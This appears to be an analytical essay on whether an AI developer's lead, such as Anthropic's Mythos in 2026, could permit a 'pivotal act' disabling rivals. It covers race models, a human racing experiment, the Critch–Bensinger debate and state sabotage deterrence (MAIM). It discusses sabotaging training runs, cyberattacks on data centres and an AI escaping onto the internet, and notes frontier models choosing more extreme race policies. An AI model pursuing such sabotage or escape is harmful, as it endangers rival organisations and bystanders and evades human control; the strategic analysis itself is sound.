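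Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). That range was too wide to plan around, because a project that needed nine months might have succeeded if the lead lasted 18 months but failed if it lasted six. There were already signs that the lead was shorter. A source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was finding "similar results to Anthropic", according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

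The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied better evidence by testing models on a simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulation with industrial equipment that the first version had failed to complete.

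OpenAI matched Anthropic's April version within weeks, at least on this test, but perhaps not the version Anthropic had by May. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. AISI also expects that networks without active defenders will become too easy a test to distinguish between the best models.

A broader measure puts OpenAI further behind. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several cyber tests. It places the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. At the trend's pace, OpenAI would have needed another four or five months to reach Mythos's score. The lead was probably between a few weeks and five months, less than the shortest time Graham gave.

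Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimated that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. This moved the latest expected date from October 2027 to June 2027.

#### Was there enough time to use it?

Finding flaws was quick. By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects produced an estimated 6,202. Reviewers had carefully assessed only 1,752 of these when Anthropic reported its initial results, and about nine in ten of those assessed were real. Someone then had to report each real flaw to the software's maintainers, who had to fix it, and Anthropic called this work the bottleneck.

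Even so, the effect was visible within three months. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many partners also used Mythos to write the fixes, which shortened the time needed to turn the capability into better security, though organisations such as hospitals still had to install the updates. Anthropic thought that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

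An attacker would have needed less time, because breaking into networks doesn't require anyone's agreement. The Mythos lead might have been long enough for an attacker to damage a great many networks. But rivals would probably have recovered from sabotage, and stopping them permanently would have taken far longer than a few weeks or months.

### How quickly do other leads disappear?

Mythos was an unusually large jump, so leads in general may be shorter. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. The top model changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median leader stayed first for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

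The seven-week figure understates how long companies stay ahead because it also counts the times a developer replaced its own best model. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead passed from one company to another. Some of the leads are also too small to matter. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 with a score of 161 to 160.

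The gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, suggests how long a capability takes to reach nearly everyone. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found that it is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

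In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This fits a warning that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave in April. He said open models would catch up in finding bugs in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A gap of six to seven months would put open models in October level with the leading models of March or April. Mythos was announced within weeks of that time, so the figure doesn't show whether open models have reached its level.

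A developer would have to complete a pivotal act before its closest rival caught up. If it missed that deadline, its task would soon become harder, because within about half a year it might have to stop everyone who could download a similar model and afford the computers to run it.

### The lead that outsiders can't see

Rankings count a model only from its release, but its developer can use it long before then. Anthropic and several partners used Mythos for weeks before its announcement. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while outsiders lacked general access. In the post, quoted by Liberty, he said Astra had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months.

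This is an employee's remark about a few products, so it can't show how far ahead OpenAI was. A company can launch a product six months early and still be level with a rival that also works with unreleased models. Sottiaux's remark is still good evidence that staff at a leading developer value early access. By the time competitors could first use Astra, OpenAI already had a better model, the unreleased one behind the Navier-Stokes solution that it announced three days after his post.

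The hidden part of a lead depends on how long each company waits before releasing a model. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. If the first finished its model five months before release and the second finished one month before, the first has a four-month lead that can't be seen in public rankings. If both finished three months before release, neither is ahead.

Two same-day announcements in the autumn suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI had similar mathematical abilities. But a company can hold a result back until it hears that a rival is about to publish, so announcing on the same day doesn't prove that both companies got their results at the same time. Public data also leave out a developer's failures, the abilities it chooses not to mention, and what a model can do with more computing than outside testers can afford. For example, Mythos was still improving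 when it reached the limit AISI set for its simulated attacks.

A hidden lead would have to be long to change the conclusion about Mythos. If a plan took a year and the visible lead was five months, the developer would need at least seven more months of lead that outsiders didn't know about. The known head start on Mythos was a matter of weeks. A lead can stay hidden for longer in mathematics, where a discovery requires no factory or test site that others might notice. Bostrom points out that cryptographers working for the British government secretly knew two of the most important ideas in public-key encryption from the early 1970s, while academics discovered them only in 1976 and 1978.

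## How does the prospect of a pivotal act change what rivals do?

A developer has to decide how fast to work and how much time to spend on precautions, even if it can't tell how far behind it is. In most industries, a company whose product arrives four months late can still sell it, learn from the leader's mistakes and perhaps overtake the leader later. But if the first AI developer to succeed can stop all the others, a developer that is four months late gets nothing for its work. Each developer then has a reason to hurry and, because testing takes time, to test less.

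Developers also have a reason to slow down, because a catastrophe would kill the staff of the company that caused it along with everyone else. Each developer therefore has to weigh the risk of losing to a rival against the risk of disaster.

### A game for two developers

An informal forum post models this choice as a game. Its author did the algebra by computer and didn't check the results carefully, but the algebra is short and the main results hold.

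Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or refrain. With probability p, a finished system causes a catastrophe, which both developers value at −1. Each developer values its own safe AI at u<sub>1</sub> and its rival's at a lower u<sub>2</sub>. If both refrain, nothing changes, which both value at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

Suppose the winner can stop the loser. Only one developer ever finishes a system, so there is only one chance of catastrophe. A developer whose rival is racing can expect:

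- (1 − p)(u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>)/2 − p if it races too
- (1 − p)u<sub>2</sub> − p if it refrains

The risk, p, is the same in both lines because the rival would take it anyway. A second racer therefore adds no danger and gains an even chance of winning. Racing is better by (1 − p)(u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>)/2, which is positive whenever p is below 1, so the best reply to a racing rival is to race, however dangerous the technology is.

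Now suppose the winner can't stop the loser, so both finish. The world survives only if both systems are safe, which has probability (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>. Racing is then worth (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>(u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>], and refraining is worth the same as before. Adding 1 to both values and dividing by 1 − p shows that refraining is better when 1 + u<sub>2</sub> is greater than (1 − p)(1 + (u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>)/2), or equivalently when p is greater than (u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>)/(2 + u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>). If a developer values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 0, this threshold is one third.

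The table gives a developer's expected value with those numbers and a 40% risk.

| | Rival races, winner can stop loser | Rival races, both finish | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer races | −0.10 | −0.46 | 0.20 |
| Developer refrains | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

If the winner can stop the loser, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −0.10 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced. If instead both would finish, each prefers to refrain once it knows the other is racing.

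The post suggests that the world may be much safer if no developer can stop the others, but that depends on p. If p is 60%, the post is right. Neither developer would race if both were going to finish, but if the winner could stop the loser, each would race if it expected the other to. If p is 20%, the world is safer when the winner can stop the loser. Both developers race in either case, and the total risk is 36% if both finish but 20% if the winner stops the loser. Defenders of pivotal acts have this benefit in mind. If p is 40%, the total risk is 40% either way, provided the developers can settle which of them holds back.

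The game's most important omission is haste, since p stays the same however hard the developers compete. Suppose a developer working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but two developers racing each other skip tests, which raises the chance to 45% for each. If the winner can stop the loser, racing is worth −0.175 and refraining −0.2, so both race and the world faces a 45% risk. If both were going to finish, racing would be worth about −0.55, so one of them would hold back and the risk would stay at 20%. With these numbers, the prospect of a pivotal act more than doubles the risk.

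The game also treats the two systems' faults as independent, but developers that train their systems in similar ways may make the same mistake. If the two systems were always either both safe or both unsafe, the second would add no danger, and racing would again be the best reply. The game also assumes that a winner's attempt to stop the loser always works and harms nobody.

### Racing to the precipice

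*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and better-known model in which teams choose how much precaution to take. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

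Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity. If e = 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can win mainly by skipping precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when safety is at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce precautions.

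If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much risk as it needs to keep the second team from trying to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and its AI is safe with probability s, the second team would have to accept a probability of safety below s − Δ to overtake. Its expected payoff would then be less than s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as Δ is at least s × e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

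The table gives the average chance of disaster from the model's formulas, with µ set to 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when a gamble would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows it has a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams also raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

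The prospect of a pivotal act would change rivals' behavior mainly by increasing enmity. A company that expects the winner to shut it down has much more to lose than one that would keep its staff and customers after losing. If this raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk for two well-informed teams rises from 42% to 67%. The exact percentages mean little, because nobody knows what µ is for real AI companies, but it is hard to see how the direction could be wrong.

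Enmity also depends on what the loser thinks the winner will do. One defender of pivotal acts argued that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first, so they need not race each other. In the model, enmity would then be zero and every team would take full precautions. But the argument requires each company to believe that its rivals are both well-meaning and competent, and several of these companies exist because their founders doubted that someone else was. A binding promise would help more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits, agreed in advance. Such a promise makes losing less bad, though it would do much less to reassure a rival that feared losing its independence rather than income.

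### What later models change

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Later models let the race continue for many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams earn money from products along the way, and a team that skips precautions may be found out and lose its customers. This gives even a team in a hurry a reason to take precautions. The prospect of a pivotal act removes much of that incentive, because a team that expects to end the race within a month doesn't need to keep its customers after that.

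In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the race and separates two reasons why companies go too fast. They compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the harm its speed might cause. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a single binding rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%.

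Most of that difference comes from the contest. Removing the contest eliminates more than nine-tenths of the extra risk, although its share falls to 65% if Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed. That averaged share is 44% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. In an idealised case where every company publishes its findings at once, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow to the joint pace.

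Gan largely assumes the race that these results describe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing on research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard, but it does show that if they do, the wish to be first probably explains much of it. A pivotal act would be a far bigger prize than the commercial one in the model.

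Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms race when the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high, even if no government makes them. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

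Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, safety research advances at half the top speed of development, and the risk of disaster is constant once the firms get ahead of safety research. If they keep pace with safety research instead, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk. Keeping pace is better for both once the risk of racing passes 5% a year. But each may still race because it expects the other to, until the risk is high enough that racing stops being stable.

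In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have no way to stop each other. In the cautious equilibrium, a leader that has gone far enough ahead of safety research pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. The leader can risk this because the worst the rival can do is take some of its profits. If the rival could use the same capability to close the leader down, waiting for the rival to catch up would be reckless.

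The two models also have opposite implications for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take fewer risks when they know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The results differ because rivals can respond only in the second model. If each developer chooses once, it can use what it knows about rivals only to decide when to gamble. Over several years, developers can also use that knowledge to catch a rival that cheats. Real developers choose repeatedly, which favours openness. The exception is near the end of a race that a pivotal act would finish, when there may be no time left to respond.

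### Do people race like this?

Economic models assume that people calculate well, which they may not do under pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player took either one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Unsafe steps earned more but also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback on winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

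The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who dislike risk would play more safely, but they found neither effect. They then looked for other patterns and found that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safely, those who were ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant in another version of the analysis. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were no more careful when they were ahead, and the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned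 tests had failed.

In the game, the setback hits only the winner, whereas in a race to AGI the winner's recklessness could also kill the loser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a rival than about how much danger they would accept. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same kind of race and followed more extreme policies than people did. A developer that asks its own model for advice on strategy should probably consider that the advice may be more extreme than a person's.

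### Does the intention alone do harm?

Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does damage even if nobody carries it out. Other organisations won't work openly with a company that intends to shut them down. The company has to hire people who can tolerate being the enemy of everyone outside it. As it grows, its staff know each other less well and begin to suspect colleagues of not supporting the plan. If the company gets a powerful enough AI, its staff will want to use it quickly, before rivals can defend themselves.

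In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch also warns that employees willing to break into a competitor's property for the greater good may disagree with their chief executive about what the greater good is. One who disagrees could therefore leave with a copy of the model on a thumb drive.

Employees who leave also talk about the plan, so Critch expects rivals to learn of it. He expects them to fear for their safety as well as their business, because an attack on their hardware could injure people nearby. Frightened rivals take more risks to reach the capability first, perhaps to perform a pivotal act of their own. In the terms of the earlier model, the plan raises enmity years before anyone can carry it out.

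John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed problems without addressing the question that matters, which is whether a developer that aims to act alone is more or less likely to prevent extinction than one that aims for joint action by governments. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the years of preparation that must come before it. Wentworth replied with the estimate mentioned earlier, that acting alone is better by several orders of magnitude. He is right that Critch needs a comparison, but he gave no calculation to support his own.

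Wentworth also thinks people reject pivotal acts because they sound like something a villain would do. He compares them to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked, he would release it at once, because official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. But the analogy omits Critch's concern, which is that rival developers, unlike viruses, may well work faster if they hear that someone plans to stop them.

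Another commenter doubted that the intention to carry out a pivotal act makes much difference, because developers already have more than enough reasons to race. The doubt is partly justified, since Critch wrote in 2022 that none of the successful AI companies was planning a pivotal act, and they have raced anyway. But a company already racing for money can race harder out of fear, so the existing reasons to race reduce the effect Critch describes but don't eliminate it.

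A harder problem for Critch is that rivals can sometimes see a company's capabilities, or hear rumours of them, but can't see its intentions. A company that could disable its competitors will worry them whatever it says about its plans. Giving up the intention to carry out a pivotal act would improve the company's own culture and hiring, but it would calm rivals only if they believed the company had given it up. A company that did mean to attack would make the same promise.

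Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected mainly to treating pivotal acts as shameful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one will be necessary. If nobody can discuss the subject openly beforehand, a developer that needs one will have to improvise at the last minute, when it is most likely to make a fatal mistake. The stigma could therefore produce the haste that Critch wants to avoid. Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%, which is lower but still high enough to justify some thought.

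Bensinger also separates two meanings of a "safer" policy. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held back tests for the virus, which reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, he says, extra procedures may make a careful AI project less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to lose to a careless one. He expects careful projects to be slower even without them, and a project short of time may cut its alignment work first.

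Critch and Bensinger disagree less than their argument suggests. Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers building them. People outside the companies could therefore do much of the open planning that Bensinger wants without any developer adopting a pivotal act as its strategy. They couldn't do all of it, because they don't know what the newest models can do.

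### Would a clear leader slow down?

A large lead can also make a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution and still wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can pause because its lead gives it time. A leader that is two years ahead can spend a year on testing, which a leader that is two weeks ahead can't do.

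The prospect of a pivotal act weakens the effect of a lead on caution. It raises enmity between rivals, so the leader needs a longer lead to be equally cautious. It also gives the leader a competing use for the lead, because time spent testing the model reduces the time left to act with it. A leader that has no such plan and expects to stay ahead has time to run the tests.

In Gan's model, when only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The rivals might not slow down at all if they saw the company's slowdown as a chance to catch up.

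#### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic was the closest thing to a cautious leader in 2026. It withheld Mythos from the public in April, although its lead was probably no more than five months. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra when no top company had much of a lead. Taken strictly, the formula predicts almost no caution from a company in that position. Developers evidently have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, their reputations and their own fear of the technology.

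Both decisions concerned releases, and a company that holds back a release can keep using the model in its own research. Withholding a strong model even keeps it from competitors, who might otherwise buy access. So these cases show that developers will give up some sales for safety, but not that they will give up their lead.

Most of the credit for a famous proof goes to whoever announces it first, so mathematics gives a better view of how AI developers behave when second place is worth little. Wright reports that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, and that the company then offered the pair a joint announcement. A developer that wanted to reduce enmity might make such an offer. But Buckmaster says that both arrangements he heard about left out Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said he couldn't consider Alpöge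 an independent academic. The offer failed, and the quarrel became public.

The mathematician Terence Tao commented that even a rumour can now set off a massive effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished. He feared that people would stop sharing promising ideas. That would be a small version of what Fudenberg and Koh warn about, because each side would know less about the other's progress and have more reason to suspect the worst.

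The November proofs that VP and VNP differ looked like another close race. Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, and acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its proof. A computer had checked the steps, so the risk was small, and an error would only have embarrassed the company. Even so, Anthropic skipped a precaution that would have taken days or weeks.

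The companies behaved differently when a mistake could have hurt other people. They reported weaknesses in encryption privately to the government instead of competing to announce them. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that some leading researchers, including some inside the companies, question whether certain future models should be released or even used internally. This fits the idea that fear of disaster can outweigh the wish to win. However, an attack on encryption may also be worth more to its owner if it stays secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies acted out of restraint or self-interest.

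The companies' public statements are consistent with the models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and the heads of several rivals supported him. A developer that fears slowing down alone can sincerely want everyone to slow down together. The White House Accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed later that month commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. That omission might leave much of the risk in place. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25% and kept racing, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on research.

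#### Would the laggards give up?

A developer that expects to lose might stop trying. Economists have studied patent races in which a firm that falls behind becomes discouraged, giving the leader less reason to hurry. A developer that is behind could also sell itself to the leader or merge with it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers because they reduce the number of teams. Merging with the leader would also remove a rival's reason to fear it.

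The prospect of a pivotal act should make companies that are behind more willing to sell, since a company that expects the leader to shut it down would rather be paid for its staff and chips first. But it has to be convinced that it can't catch up. The leader has changed about a dozen times since GPT-4, so in 2026 a developer that was second in March could reasonably hope to be first in May. A company that is behind can also buy the leader's product while developing its own, as Meta reportedly does by spending billions of dollars a year on Claude.

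A long lead would change that calculation, and it is also when a pivotal act would look most feasible. The developer that was behind would then have to choose between a poor chance of catching up and dependence on a rival that might be about to disable it. The laggard might steal the leader's model, take a reckless gamble on its own, or persuade a government to intervene before the leader was ready.

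## How would governments respond to a developer close to such power?

A government's options depend on where the developer is. It can send inspectors to a company on its own territory, take it to court or take it over, but if the company is in a rival state, the government can only negotiate, spy, sabotage or fight. It also has a reason to act early against a rival's developer, because it may have no chance once that developer succeeds.

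Preventive action means using force or sabotage now because one expects the other side to be much stronger later. Pre-emption means striking first when an attack seems about to happen. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably.

### Why attack before losing anything?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because a state growing stronger can't bind itself to hold back later. Robert Powell develops this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

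Suppose country A's leading developer is close to a model that could disable every rival project, and country B has nothing like it. The two countries dispute a stake worth 1, perhaps control over how the world uses advanced AI. If they fight now, B wins the stake with probability 0.6. Once A's model is ready, B would win with probability 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself at either time, so fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B.

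If B waits, A can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a later war and will reject any settlement that gives it less. B can then get at most 0.3 by bargaining later, so it does better to attack now.

Both sides would have preferred a deal. A gets only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the early war, so it would gladly keep 0.4 of the stake and promise B the other 0.6 in return for peace. But when the time came to hand over B's share, A could get 0.7 by breaking its promise. Even if A's present leaders are sincere, B has to consider what A will want once it is strong.

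B has this incentive whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined damage war would do to the two sides. Here the chance falls by 0.4 and the damage is 0.2. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can make an attack less likely to work, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. The table shows how much of each would be just enough to prevent an attack in the example.

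| Change | Value to B of fighting now | Most B can get later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Better defences cut B's present chance of winning to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Retaliation raises B's cost of fighting now to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shared technology raises B's later chance of winning to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Retaliation is the least reliable of these, because A has to know whom to punish. Mueller notes that an attacker might be able to hide its role in a cyberattack, the sabotage of a machine or an assassination, though not in a missile strike. An outside authority that could enforce A's promise would also remove the incentive, but no such body has authority over the great powers.

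Speed matters because a slow shift in power leaves time for concessions that A can't take back. If half the stake were available before A's model was ready, A could hand over that half at once, giving B as much as it expects to get from fighting. If a developer goes from ordinary to decisive power within a few months, its government has little time to arrange such concessions.

In the same RAND volume, Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states as much as it does in this example. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade one that might still have some working nuclear weapons. If he is right, B's survival would be secure, but it could still lose its markets, its allies and its influence over AI. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, so leaders who wrongly believe a rival is about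 to escape nuclear retaliation could start the war that Fearon thinks unnecessary.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to make this incentive a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it afterwards.

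Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has a reason not to try. The methods range from secretly spoiling a training run to open cyberattacks and the physical destruction of data centres. In the example, B's threat is believable because B would rather fight than wait. A gets 0.3 if it builds the model and B attacks, but it can get between 0.3 and 0.5 from a settlement if it leaves the balance of power alone.

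The theory depends on four assumptions:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger them anyway.
2. The other powers understand this and watch one another's projects.
3. They can disable a threatening project before it succeeds.
4. They can do so without starting a general war.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think deterrence of this kind arises naturally but has to be maintained. They want states to make clear how they would escalate, improve their means of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill civilians. They also want states to develop ways to verify what a project is for, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

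MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that MAD kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first futile. MAIM, by contrast, works only if a first strike succeeds. In the example, a secure nuclear arsenal makes fighting now worth very little, while MAIM requires the value of fighting now to stay at 0.5.

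### Could rivals see the threshold and act in time?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise several objections to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr repeats them in a later essay. They doubt the threat itself, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might only have to spoil the few largest training runs. Even then, a developer could restart a lost run elsewhere, so the saboteur would have to keep succeeding.

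Detecting the threat in time is even harder. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), MAIM relies too heavily on monitoring chips, computing power and data centres, which satellites and trade records can reveal. Better algorithms, designs and uses of data can matter as much and leave fewer traces. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 had needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models.

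Spies might give a government some idea of how close another country's project is to such power, but they may also learn how to copy it. The country being watched can't tell whether a spy came to check on the project or to steal from it. It also has good reason to spread false reports that the project is going badly. The United States alone had at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in 2025, so there are many projects to watch.

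The unreleased models of 2026 make this worse. A foreign intelligence agency that relied on public rankings would have missed the model behind OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution.

An observer might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid. In the example, suppose B isn't sure that A's model will change the balance, and that the two sides always settle halfway between their limits. B would get 0.6 if the balance stays as it is and 0.2 if the model works. Fighting is worth 0.5 to B, so B does better to attack if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is more than one in four. A state that attacked whenever it saw exactly a one-in-four chance would be wrong about the threat three times in four.

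The bar for attacking falls further if sabotage brings smaller losses. If fighting set each side back by 0.02 instead of 0.1, B would attack when it saw more than one chance in twenty. These numbers are based on sabotage settling the matter for good, which it rarely does. Still, the difficulty is real, because the deniable, low-loss methods that make MAIM's threat believable are also the ones a nervous government is most likely to use by mistake.

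#### Where is the red line?

Deterrence also requires the two sides to agree roughly on what they must not do. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* says MAD works partly because its red line is clear, since everybody knows what a nuclear attack is. AI development offers no equally obvious event. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* starts from the general theory of deterrence, which requires a clearly communicated line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it, and concludes that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

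Drawing the line at superintelligence itself is easier to justify but leaves almost no time to respond. An earlier line, such as a certain number of chips, is easier to observe but would cover many harmless projects. Each side would be tempted to go just up to the line, wherever it was.

A saboteur also has a conversion time, because its analysts have to notice the danger and convince their leaders, the leaders have to approve an attack, and the attack has to work. If the developer's lead is only a few months, all of this has to happen within those months. Rehman and his colleagues add that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked might be able to block the attack altogether. A state that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to hide its project and hurry, and its rivals have a reason to strike on weaker evidence.

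#### How do MAIM's defenders reply?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, again argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful question is how to make those threats less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who write as if governments could choose to avoid the problem, but it means that safety depends on the stabilising measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects some of the verification to come from AI tools that don't exist yet, and they may arrive after states need them.

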